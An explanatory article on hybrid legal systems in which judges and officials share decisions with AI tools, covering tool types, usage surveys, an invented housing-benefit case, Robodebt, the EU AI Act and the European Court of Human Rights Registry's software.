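# Human judges with AI tools: how to design and evaluate shared decision-making in administrative and European human rights law

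## What a hybrid legal system is and where it is in use

Courts and public authorities use software for more and more of the work that surrounds a legal decision. Programs sort incoming files, search for precedents, estimate how a case will end, and draft letters and judgments. Usually a person still signs the result. A hybrid legal system is an arrangement of this kind: a legal professional and an AI tool both contribute to a decision, and the professional signs it. The professional may be a judge, or an official in a tax office, an immigration service or a housing department. As the decision-maker, he or she is legally responsible for the decision. (Comparative lawyers also apply the phrase to places such as Scotland that mix civil law with common law, which is a different subject.)

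The definition excludes a tax assessment that a computer issues without human review, since no professional signs it. It also excludes a brief that a lawyer writes with a chatbot, because a brief is not a decision, though a judge who relies on it can repeat its errors. A chronology that a tool extracts from the case file for the judge is included. Although it contains no view on who should win, the choice of events can greatly influence a judge who works from it.

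Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has described a tool that is a borderline case of a hybrid system. According to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), English judges write their judgments as usual, then use the tool to suggest how to anonymise them, and can accept or reject each suggestion. The judge has decided the outcome before using the tool, so it affects only the published text.

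### Two meanings of "hybrid"

Researchers use "hybrid" in two senses. In human-machine collaboration, a person and a program work on the same task. A neuro-symbolic hybrid is a program that combines written rules or logic with machine learning. For instance, a language model can pick the relevant facts out of a file, and hand-written rules then draw the conclusion. *Hybrid Approaches to Legal Technologies*, a call for papers for a journal issue with a June 2026 deadline, uses the term "hybrid intelligence" for both.

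A hybrid legal system is one in which humans and machines work together. "Hybrid" can also describe a neuro-symbolic program, which combines machine learning with explicit rules, but such a program is not a hybrid legal system if it issues parking fines on its own. A judge who puts questions to an ordinary chatbot is part of a hybrid legal system, even if nobody has written legal rules into the chatbot. Confusing the two senses leads to bad inferences from experiments. If a neuro-symbolic program classifies cases more accurately than a purely learned one, that does not show whether a judge decides better with either of them.

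### Four kinds of tool

People build these tools in different ways, so what a decision-maker can check also differs. For example, entitlement to housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of people on low incomes, might depend on who lives in the flat and what they earn.

A rule-based program applies the law as its programmers wrote it into code, for example by paying a set amount if a household's income is below one limit and its rent is above another. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access to the code can see why. The program's weakness is that somebody must supply the facts in the form the rules require. Before it can calculate the payment, an official must decide whether a relative who sleeps on the sofa belongs to the household.

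Developers build a predictive model differently, from past files whose outcome they know, such as whether an investigation found an overpayment. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. The model then produces a score for each new file. If it is well calibrated, about eight in ten files with a score of 0.8 would turn out to contain an overpayment. The other two claimants have done nothing wrong, and the score alone does not show which ones they are. The score also reproduces any skew in the old investigations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, adopted in June 2023, explains how a trained model differs from classical programming. People can directly inspect the model's framework code, network set-up and training data, but they need further, rather complex techniques to understand the logic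 by which it gets from input to output.

A factor model is a map, written with legal experts, of the issues and factors that lead to a legal conclusion. If a relative is staying on someone's sofa, for example, the issue might be whether they share a "common household". A shared purse and a long stay would be factors in favour, and a separate lease elsewhere would be a factor against. A user marks which factors are present, and the program works out the conclusion and shows the steps that led to it. Lawyers can dispute each part of the map. They also have to draw it by hand for each area of law, redraw it when the case law changes, and decide in each case whether a factor is present, which is often the hard part.

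Predictive models and factor models can share a label. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps an inventory of court tools. In its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), the category "prediction of litigation outcomes" covers both tools built on symbolic representations of legal knowledge and tools that learn patterns from large datasets. A judge who hears that a tool "predicts outcomes" would therefore need to ask which kind it is.

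The last type of tool is a language model with document retrieval. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. Without access to sources, it can produce a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), one judge describes a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the eleven cases in it were fake. Retrieval is meant to prevent this. The program searches a database of judgments and statutes for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model composes an answer from them, usually with links. This makes invented cases less likely, but Jaitley and colleagues point out that it does less to prevent other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a real case decided.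 The journalist Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, cites a 2024 Stanford University study that found mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries to the retrieval tools of two large legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies told the Washington Post that their tools have improved significantly since then, and an error rate from 2024 is a poor guide to a product of late 2026.

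### Where the decisions fall

Administrative law has two decision-makers, a public authority and a court. The authority first establishes the facts, applies the statute and sends the person a decision. If the person objects, the court reviews the decision, typically checking whether the authority had the power to act, got the facts right, gave adequate reasons and stayed within the discretion the law gave it. The depth of review varies. German administrative courts investigate the facts themselves, whereas an English court on judicial review mostly accepts the authority's findings of fact unless they are irrational.

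An AI tool used by the authority affects every file, including the great majority that no court ever sees, while a tool used by the court affects how the authority's decisions are reviewed. The court works largely from the file that the authority compiled. If a risk score prompted the authority to act and nobody put the score in the file, the judge may review the decision without learning that a tool was involved.

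The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) stands outside this sequence. It hears complaints that one of the 46 states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) has violated a person's rights. Applicants must first use the remedies their national courts offer, and then have four months from the final national decision to apply. The Strasbourg Court decides whether the state breached the Convention, for example by denying a fair hearing, and can award compensation. It does not annul a benefit decision or work out what somebody should have received. It has its own software for handling applications. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is a separate institution that interprets EU law.

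### How much courts use these tools

The best figures on individual judges come from the United States. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in four types of court, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Respondents used legal research products with built-in AI more than general chatbots.

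Judges used the tools most often for legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Of the 110 who answered, only five (4.5%) ticked "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) ticked "make decisions". These last two figures are somewhat doubtful, because the questionnaire defined neither phrase and it is hard to see how research on the law of a pending case could fail to inform the decision. The answers are also not quite consistent, since fifteen judges who had reported using some tool also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". With a response rate of 22.3% and only six replies from appeal judges, the survey supports only a rough picture of occasional use. Judges with strong feelings about AI in either direction may have been more likely to answer.

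The survey also shows that the person who uses AI is not always the judge who signs the ruling. Judges reported more research with AI by their clerks and other staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and some wrote that they did not know whether their staff used it. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use. A judge can therefore be part of a hybrid legal system without knowing it. Wu reports that two federal judges had to correct court documents containing nonexistent cases and false quotations, which they attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, uses AI openly. He told Wu that he has it build a timeline of the case, sometimes asks it for questions to put to the lawyers, and in fields he knows well may have it draft the ruling once he has decided.

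For England and Wales, the sources give rules for judges' use of AI but no figures on how much they use it. In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) commits to AI that will "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", according to the statement as quoted by Legal Cheek, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. In *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, Rose (2026) reports that the judiciary has piloted AI for summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis, plain-language writing and administrative tasks. The pilots also tested how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed, but Rose gives no figures from them.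 Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. In April 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) announced in its guidance that Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose tool, was available on judges' own devices.

CEPEJ's inventory, which gives the widest view of Europe, lists 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Of those 51, CEPEJ classes 33 as decision support, 25 as information and assistance, 14 as sorting and workflow, 11 as anonymisation and 2 as outcome prediction, with many tools counted in two categories. Decision support is a broad category that includes programs that summarise texts or calculate compensation, and StruKI, a German project for processing legal-aid applications and preparing cost orders. A Bulgarian model goes further by generating draft judicial acts as well as analysing past judgments for patterns. CEPEJ has received no reports of decision-making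 without any human supervision.

The total of 176 counts entries, so it is a poor measure of how often people use the tools. Some countries report the modules of one large system separately, a significant number of tools are still pilots, and the list includes older digitalisation projects and an Australian platform for separating couples. According to CEPEJ, people report that AI makes legal work faster, but there is so far no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. This is partly because countries have no systematic way of collecting data on the effects, and CEPEJ adds that developers often pursue the technology for its own sake. Outside Europe, a trial of a judges' assistant in Pakistan has tried to measure some of these effects.

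The Court of Justice of the European Union has moved from experimenting with AI tools towards using them. By 2023, a network of staff from its departments and judges' chambers had proposed 30 initiatives and tested 20 of them in small trials. The court planned tools that suggest subject matters and keywords for new cases, detect references in documents, transcribe hearings and find related judgments. It was more cautious about outcome prediction, proposing only an internal study, and it made a new management board responsible for drawing "red lines" around uses that are too risky. By January 2026, when it adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026), the court was gradually deploying AI tools, some of them to assist with judicial functions, under the rule that judges "remain in full control" and that no AI system takes on decision-making responsibilities.

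All of these figures and rules concern courts, not the benefit offices, tax authorities and immigration services where administrative decisions begin and where a tool can affect the most people.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. Ms Lenart, a cleaner in a state bound by the Convention, receives 310 euros a month in housing benefit. The benefit ends by statute if her household includes another adult with an income above a certain limit. The statute lets the city decide whether to reclaim money already paid.

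Every month the city runs a predictive model over all current claims. The model gives each file a score from 0 to 100, and files at 80 or above go to an official. Ms Lenart's file scores 86, mainly because a second adult has been registered at her address for fourteen months and because she has changed employers twice. The official's screen shows the score in red but not these reasons. The second adult is her brother. When the official asks, Ms Lenart says that he stayed for eleven weeks after an operation, moved out and forgot to change his registration.

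The official has forty flagged files that week. He concludes that the brother still belongs to the household, ends the benefit and reclaims fourteen months of payments, or 4,340 euros. A language model drafts the letter. The only reason given is that "the composition of your household has changed", and the letter does not mention a score. The official changes one date and signs.

Ms Lenart goes to the administrative court. A court assistant uses a language model to summarise the 380-page file in six pages. The summary includes the registration but omits the brother's lease on another flat, which is on page 212. The judge works from the summary, looks up a few pages of the file, writes the judgment herself and dismisses the claim. The appeal court declines to hear the case.

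A newspaper then reports on the city's model, and Ms Lenart learns of the score for the first time. She applies to the Strasbourg Court within the four-month limit. She complains that she did not have the fair hearing guaranteed by Article 6 of the Convention, and that the state, by taking away her benefit, breached the protection of property in Article 1 of Protocol No. 1. Her application goes to the Registry, the lawyers and staff who prepare cases for the judges.

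## Which tasks to give to the tool

In Ms Lenart's case, software scored her file, drafted the letter that ended her benefit and summarised the dispute for the judge. People signed both decisions, but how much that protected her from a bad tool depends on what the software did and whether they could have caught its mistakes. Many lawyers would still regard the signatures as her main protection.

### Why assistance seems safer than delegation

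The common view is that AI may assist judges but must not replace them. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reports that European judges declared in the Ljubljana Statement of May 2025 that "AI should never replace human judges". In van der Meer's *AI must not take the place of the judge* (2026), the Groningen legal scholar Benedikt Schmitz agrees, though he expects AI to save time. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a New York court committee advises that judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. EU legislators rely on the same idea well beyond the courts. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the primary safeguard against the risks of automation in EU law as a human in the loop, a person who must approve or may change a tool's output before it takes effect.

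Supporters give technological, legal and psychological grounds for this view. The technological ground is that software has bugs, outsiders can manipulate it, and it can behave unexpectedly even when nobody has tampered with it. A person who checks the output before it takes effect can stop some of the resulting errors.

The legal ground concerns responsibility and authority. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or discipline it. A court judgment is also an act of the state, and the state acts through the people it has appointed as judges. If software decided alone, it would be doubtful whether the result was a judgment. Judicial independence and the right to a fair trial also presuppose an identifiable judge.

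The psychological argument for AI assistance is that people feel more comfortable when a human is involved. They want somebody to blame when things go wrong, perhaps even if that means more errors. People may also favour a judge with an AI assistant because it looks like a sensible compromise between a court without AI and a court run by AI. Marketing researchers know that most people who are offered cheap, mid-priced and expensive versions of a product buy the mid-priced one.

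Only the technological ground concerns the quality of decisions, and it holds only if the human catches errors. If a judge signs without reading, the state can still hold the judge responsible, and the parties may feel reassured as long as they don't know.

### The case against assistance

Some legal scholars think that assistance can be more dangerous than open delegation. Their argument has five premises:

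1. Judges and language models reach their results differently. A judge, at least in the civil-law tradition, starts from a general rule and applies it to the case. A model generates text from patterns in a great many earlier texts. Even when the results match, a model can go wrong in ways that a human colleague would not.
2. People tend to assume that a tool works the way they do, so they look for the wrong mistakes. They are especially bad at spotting errors in tasks they do poorly themselves, which are the tasks where help is most attractive.
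3. Attention and skill fade. Someone who monitors a mostly reliable system stops noticing its failures, and a judge who seldom works through a file from scratch gets worse at it.
4. The tool therefore shapes part of the outcome, although formally the judge decides everything and nobody can see the tool's share.
5. Because everyone counts on the judge as a safeguard, courts adopt tools that they would never have trusted to work alone.

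If this is right, assistance becomes delegation without the precautions that open delegation would require, such as a statute permitting it and thorough testing of the tool. It may also raise a constitutional problem. Article 92 of the German Basic Law entrusts judicial power to the courts, and researchers in a University of Münster project see this monopoly as at risk when AI recommendations that are hard to understand largely shape decisions. On this reading, the legal reason for having a human in the loop also counts against some forms of assistance.

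The proposed remedy is to divide the work between humans and tools. Judging involves many tasks, and some of them have never needed a judge, such as giving parties information about forms, putting a finished judgment into a template or transcribing a hearing. A court can test a tool on one of these tasks and then hand the whole task over to it. In other tasks, the human's and the tool's contributions can't be separated, as when a judge edits reasons that a model drafted. Someone should deliberately decide whether a human or a tool does each of these tasks, even if that means banning AI from it. In Ms Lenart's city, for example, software could report every change in the population register, and the official could decide who belongs to a household without seeing a score.

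*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close interaction between human and AI. When an official only approves or rejects a finished recommendation, an auditor can later compare it with the decision, but when a judge has put twenty questions to a chatbot and rewritten a draft in between, it is hard to say who contributed what, even with a full log. The paper also argues that choosing between these arrangements involves an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the AI technically, so dividing the tasks well would not remove every difficulty.

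The argument depends on whether attention and skill fade, which is an empirical question, and the research on lost skills mostly concerns pilots, drivers and doctors. Judges are plausibly similar, but that is an extrapolation. Research also suggests that attention declines most when automation covers only some tasks and the person has to do others while monitoring it. A judge who has handed transcription to a tool but must still check every transcript is in that position. Dividing the work therefore helps only if the judge really stops monitoring the delegated task, and then the testing beforehand has to be good enough for the judge to rely on the tool without checking its output.

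### Replies from those who favour assistance

Defenders of AI assistance argue that judges without it are inconsistent, have biases and get tired, so a tool that reduces those errors could be worth having even if it introduces some new ones. Critics answer that the new errors differ in kind and cannot be weighed against the old ones, but that seems too strong. Ms Lenart loses the same 4,340 euros whether a tired official or an AI summary caused the wrongful reclaim, and one can count how often each happens.

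Another reply is that judges do not follow tools very much. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) finds that advice from AI tools has so far changed judges' decisions on pretrial detention and sentencing only modestly, if at all. If so, judges have not slid into delegating those decisions to the tools. But the finding also weakens the hope that the tools will make judges better, and it mostly concerns risk scores, which a judge sees as separate advice and can ignore. A summary is harder to ignore if it is the only version of the file the judge has read.

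The best evidence for assistance comes from a narrower task, reviewing requests for default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial on debt-collection cases in which the creditor asks for judgment because the defendant has not responded. People who reviewed these requests with a purpose-built tool that highlighted passages and gave citations were faster and more accurate. The paper suggests it may be the first study of human-AI collaboration on a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, whereas summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

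These results count against a general rule that intertwined work is worse than divided work. They also suggest that some assistance goes well because it sends the reader to the original text, as a highlight does, whereas a summary can replace that text. But reviewing a default judgment is close to working through a checklist, and law students are not judges with a full docket. It would therefore be rash to infer that a tool helps equally with a contested question, such as who belongs to a household.

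*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over AI systems and should not be solely responsible for overseeing them. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies. Such a body could require evidence that human checking works before a court adopts a tool. Critics of AI assistance welcome this but worry that courts would learn to write the required justifications without changing much.

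### Does judging require capacities that AI lacks?

Elisabeth Paar, a public-law scholar at the University of Graz, makes the stronger claim that current AI cannot judge at all. She argues that this will most likely remain so because the obstacle is how AI works, not how much computing power or data it has.

Paar starts from the role of the judge and asks what someone must be able to do to fill it. She argues that an AI system could in principle qualify if it had three capacities that every judge needs. The first is the social skill to establish the facts, for instance by assessing an upset witness. The second is the legal skill to find and interpret the applicable norms and exercise discretion. The third is the ability to justify the result. Paar imagines residents who sue a chemical company over contaminated groundwater. The judge has to hear distressed families, weigh conflicting epidemiological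 studies, apply environmental law and explain to laypeople what counts as proof of causation.

In Paar's view, AI imitates all of this without doing it. She draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. A program may give the right answer every time and still not follow the law, because it neither understands the rule nor is committed to it. For Paar, well-written opinions don't change this, because the reasoning in an opinion is part of making the decision, so without a legal decision there is no legal reasoning either.

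A critic can reply that human minds are opaque too, and that parties see only the result and the stated reasons. Paar concedes the opacity but answers that we understand human errors better because we share a human nature with the judge. She adds that legal systems have ways of managing these errors, above all the duty to give reasons. She also admits that our familiarity with human errors can make us overlook systematic human bias.

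Her case mixes two kinds of claim. The first is about what programs can do, such as apply a general rule correctly to unfamiliar facts or detect a contradiction in testimony. We can test for these abilities, and the results may change with each generation of models. The second is about whether correct performance without understanding counts as judging. This claim is more durable because it depends on what we want from courts, which no test score will settle.

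Paar objects to AI judges and leaves room for targeted uses of AI, but her objection also applies to some kinds of assistance. If giving reasons is part of deciding, then contrary to the premise of the New York advice, a judge cannot hand over the drafting and keep the judgment, at least for the passages that justify the outcome. Having a tool fill in the parties' names and the procedural history would be unobjectionable.

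### Bound and discretionary decisions

Courts and authorities that share work with an AI tool need a way to decide which tasks to give it. Lawyers often start by distinguishing bound decisions, whose outcome the law fixes once the facts are known, from discretionary decisions, which leave the authority a choice. On this view, software can make bound decisions because they involve no choice.

Under Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act, meaning a binding decision in an individual case, entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the statutory conditions are met. It has a margin of assessment when courts accept its evaluation of whether those conditions are met, as they do in a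 few areas such as the grading of certain examinations. German tax and social-benefits law have their own provisions on automation.

If section 35a governed Ms Lenart's case, it would allow full automation of the decision to end her benefit, which was bound, provided a statute permitted it, but would forbid full automation of the decision to reclaim past payments, which was discretionary. Yet the official made his mistake in the bound decision, when he concluded that the brother still belonged to the household. "Household" is a vague term, but under German doctrine a vague term does not by itself give the authority a margin of assessment, because a court can review its application in full. A decision can therefore be bound and still require someone to weigh a lease, a registration and an eleven-week stay.

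Section 35a also covers only decisions made without any human involvement, which leaves a gap that worries critics of assistance. If a tool recommends that the city reclaim the full amount and an official signs, the section does not apply, even if he signs every such recommendation he sees.

### Robodebt: a simple calculation that went wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard case for the idea that the difficulty lies in the facts and that arithmetic, at least, is safe to automate. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to find people who had supposedly received too much in social benefits. A rule-based program, with no machine learning, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income employers had reported to the tax office.

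The two sets of data covered different periods. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the tax data usually gave a total for a year or for the whole period of a job. If the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the program filled the gap by averaging. It divided the total by the number of fortnights in the period and treated the result as the actual income in each of them:

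assumed fortnightly income = total reported income ÷ number of fortnights

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight. A recipient may earn 100 dollars a fortnight without any reduction, and every dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Someone works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns 1,200 dollars in each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit, 6,500 dollars in total. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

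| | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | $15,600 | $15,600 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | $500 | $250 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $3,250 |
| Supposed debt | $0 | $3,250 |

The program divides 15,600 by 26 and gets 600 dollars. That is 500 above the free amount, so it cuts the benefit by 250 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and produces a debt of 3,250 dollars. The arithmetic is correct, but the method is legally wrong because the statute made the benefit depend on income in a particular fortnight. An annual average is evidence of that income only if the person earned about the same all year. Many people on benefits don't, because they move in and out of casual work.

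In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging of this kind was not valid. In 2021 the same court approved a class-action settlement and said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars in debts from roughly 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

In its most automated form, Robodebt was not a hybrid legal system, since no official reviewed each debt. It is still a fair test of the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions, because calculating a benefit debt involves almost no discretion. But officials had already made an important choice when they decided what the program should do if fortnightly figures were missing, and the program applied that choice hundreds of thousands of times. Before Robodebt, staff had looked into mismatches and could ask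 the employer for payroll records. The new process left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Anyone who hands a calculation to software therefore has to examine where the inputs come from and what happens when one is missing, as well as the formula.

### Preparatory and decisive tasks

Tasks can also be divided by how close they are to the outcome, so that a tool may prepare the decision but a human makes it. According to *From Process to Evidence*, the New York court system's AI policy treats translation and transcription tools as less sensitive than tools for substantive legal work such as drafting.

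Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A tool can therefore be high-risk even if it only assists. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the German justice ministry considers that the Act consistently classes decision-support systems for judges and prosecutors as high-risk. High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and security, and on human oversight under Article 14. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027.

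The word "consistently" is too strong, because the Act makes some exceptions. Recital 61, in the preamble, excludes from the high-risk category purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. Article 6(3) adds a general exception for systems in Annex III areas that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome. It covers, among others, systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment. It never applies to systems that profile people. The provider decides whether the exception applies and must document that assessment.

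In Ms Lenart's case, the city's score is clearly high-risk under the Act, since Annex III also lists systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public benefits or to reclaim them, and the score profiles claimants. The court's summariser is harder to classify. It arguably helps the judge to research and interpret facts, which would make it high-risk, but a provider could call it preparatory because the judge makes the legal assessment afterwards and can open the file at any time.

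Yet the summary may have determined the outcome, because the lease it omitted was strong evidence that the brother lived elsewhere. The judge could check every statement in the summary against the file, but she could find omissions only by reading the file itself, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Links to sources don't solve this problem, because the summary has no links to documents it omits.

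Choosing what to include in a summary can also prejudge a legal question. For example, whether to mention a person's lease on another flat depends on what makes someone a member of a household. The lease matters little if membership depends on registration, but it may be the most important document in the file if membership depends on where the person actually lives. Leaving it out in effect applies the stricter, registration-based test before the judge has considered which test is right, even though the summary contains no added facts or opinions.

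Transcription can have the same effect on a smaller scale, for instance if the software drops the word "not" from a witness's answer. But the witness and both lawyers were in the room and can correct the record, whereas nobody had read Ms Lenart's summary alongside the file. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a wrong output could change the result, and who could notice the error, than to ask how early the task comes in the proceedings.

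### Low and high stakes

Others would choose tasks according to the stakes. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German expert network on AI, lists AI's possible contributions to judging in order of increasing impact, up to a "robot judge" for straightforward cases. Deputat, in a thesis at Central European University, proposes safeguards that vary with the sum in dispute and the case's complexity. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, the American legal writer Lat suggests trying AI decisions in minor cases if all parties consent. He would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket.

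There are good reasons to give small cases to the tool. A wrong parking fine is easy to refund, and a person who waits a year for a hearing over a small sum is also badly served. Lat's condition of consent matters, but it offers less protection if the human hearing takes so long that nobody can realistically choose it.

Money is an imperfect measure of stakes, however. Ms Lenart's 4,340 euros would be a minor claim in most courts, but it is a very large sum for a cleaner who needs help with her rent. A small case can also be difficult, as hers was. The number of cases matters too. The Robodebt figures average about 4,100 dollars per person, an amount that many systems would send to a small-claims track, but together they made up one of the largest failures in Australian public administration.

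Errors in small cases are also the least likely to be corrected, because an appeal often costs more than the sum in dispute. Suppose a court lets a tool decide 50,000 claims a year, each for around 300 euros, and the tool gets 2% of them, or 1,000, wrong. If one in twenty of the people who wrongly lost appeals, 950 errors stand, and the 50 appeals may be too scattered to reveal a pattern. A court that wants to start with low-stakes cases would therefore need to have people redecide a random sample of them, including cases in which nobody complained.

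## The path of an application to the Strasbourg Court

When Ms Lenart's application reaches the Strasbourg Court, about 58,000 others are already pending. This estimate is based on a May 2026 talk by Uğur Erdal, who heads the Registry's unit for armed-conflict cases. He said that around 7,500 individual applications concerned conflicts and that these made up 13% of the total. The Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, included his talk in its *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), along with the Registry's detailed account of its software.

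Applications often come in waves. At the same meeting, Hasan Bakırcı, a section registrar, explained that one defect in a national legal system can lead to tens of thousands of near-identical complaints to Strasbourg. The Court has received about 130,000 complaints against Türkiye since 2016, the year of the attempted coup. Another 10,000 arrived in the first months of 2026, mostly from dismissed civil servants, and Bakırcı expected 15,000 to 20,000 over the year. The Registry built much of its software to handle such waves.

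### From registration to the Grand Chamber

At registration, Registry staff check whether the applicant has completed the form and attached the necessary documents, as Rule 47 of the Court's rules requires. No judge takes part in this check. An incomplete form normally does not stop the four-month time limit for applying from running, so a missing document can end a case at this stage.

The Registry has special measures for applications that arrive in large numbers. Under the President's supervision, the Registrar may suspend the registration of repetitive applications until judges have ruled on a representative case. A French website, for instance, generated nearly 18,000 almost identical applications against the Covid health pass. The judges rejected the lead case as an abuse of the right to apply, and most of the other applicants never sent in a valid form. For the new Turkish dismissal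 cases, the Registry requires applicants to complete the form electronically and add a standard cover page with a QR code.

A Registry lawyer then sorts the registered applications. Those that look clearly inadmissible go to a single judge. Those covered by settled case law go to a committee of three judges, and the rest go to a chamber of seven. The judges can disagree with the lawyer's choice, but it largely determines how much attention an application gets.

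For a single-judge case, the lawyer goes through the application complaint by complaint and enters the results in a software module, which produces a draft decision with standardised reasons. In exceptional cases, the lawyer can adapt the reasons. The draft is checked and validated before it goes to the judge. Once the judge has decided, the system generates the letters. The applicant receives the decision in English or French with a covering letter in their own language, and cannot appeal. In 2024 the Court issued 22,210 inadmissibility decisions in this way, roughly a hundred per working day. Applicants now wait three to six months on average.

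Committees deal mainly with repetitive complaints, such as those about overcrowded prisons, excessively long court proceedings and unenforced national judgments. The Registry has 205 modules for these complaints, covering all articles of the Convention. After a lawyer decides that settled case law applies, the module records the complaints, calculates the sum for a friendly settlement or compensation, and generates the letters, settlement declarations and draft judgments. The Court tells governments that it does not need their observations in these cases unless they dispute the facts. It delivered 10,412 judgments and decisions with the modules in 2024. A case ends about a year after the Court notifies the government.

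In a chamber case the government and the applicant normally exchange written arguments, a Registry lawyer helps to prepare the draft, and the judges deliberate and vote. Either party then has three months to ask for referral to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which accepts few requests. A chamber can also hand a case to the Grand Chamber before deciding it, as happened in 2024 with three cases about migrants at Belarus's borders with Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. The Registry had to coordinate submissions from 62 applicants, 11 intervening states and many other organisations. Fifteen months after the hearings, the judges were still deliberating.

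Ms Lenart's application could go to a single judge or to a chamber. Much of it resembles a complaint that national courts got the facts wrong, which Strasbourg judges usually reject because they do not act as a further court of appeal. A lawyer who reads it quickly might therefore send it to a single judge. If the lawyer notices the undisclosed score, they might see a new question about fair hearings and send it to a chamber instead.

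### What the Registry uses, tests and plans

Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz, the Registry's director of filtering and support services, distinguishes automation, which follows predefined rules, from AI, which can learn. By his definition, the modules are automation, and so are the Registry's 2,300 templates and macros in 40 languages, which assemble a text from the user's answers to a series of questions. The templates and macros produced more than 155,000 letters in 2024. A judge who signs a decision from such a module is still part of a hybrid legal system, because the module's menu of standard reasons contributes to the decision even though nobody trained it on data.

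The Registry has so far used AI for tasks less directly connected to the outcome. Its tools monitor the network for attacks, help edit videos and assist the Court's programmers. Since 2022, translators have also tested neural machine translation, which is trained on large collections of texts in two languages. It produces a first draft quickly and translates simple texts correctly, but renders concepts from the case law imprecisely or inconsistently, so a professional still has to revise its drafts.

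The Registry is also testing a chatbot that searches its internal documents on procedure. Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law at University College London, described to the meeting a more ambitious plan for a chatbot that would answer legal questions using the Court's case law. Ryngielewicz mentions only the procedural one. The difference matters because a mistake about which form to send is easier to correct than a mistake about what the Convention requires.

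Two larger projects would use software at stages closer to the decision. One is an online application form, which the Registry was about to test internally in May 2026. It will begin as an electronic copy of the paper form. Later, AI would guide applicants through it, translate and summarise their applications, and classify their complaints. A Registry lawyer would check the AI's output against the file and decide what each complaint amounts to in law before a judge sees it.

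The other project, the Case Processing Gateway, will collect the data needed to identify the legal problem in a new application, send the application to a single judge, committee or chamber, and use the same data to prepare draft decisions almost automatically. The Registry has finished the parts for inadmissible and repetitive cases and is working on the part for notifying governments of well-founded applications. It expects to automate at least some of this process soon with AI tools it is now developing.

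The Court's guidelines require that AI assist judges without replacing them, that its results be explainable and traceable, and that data stay in Europe. Ryngielewicz gives many figures for what the software produces but none for how often a lawyer corrects a module's draft or a judge rejects one. Those rates would be more useful for evaluating the human check than the number of letters.

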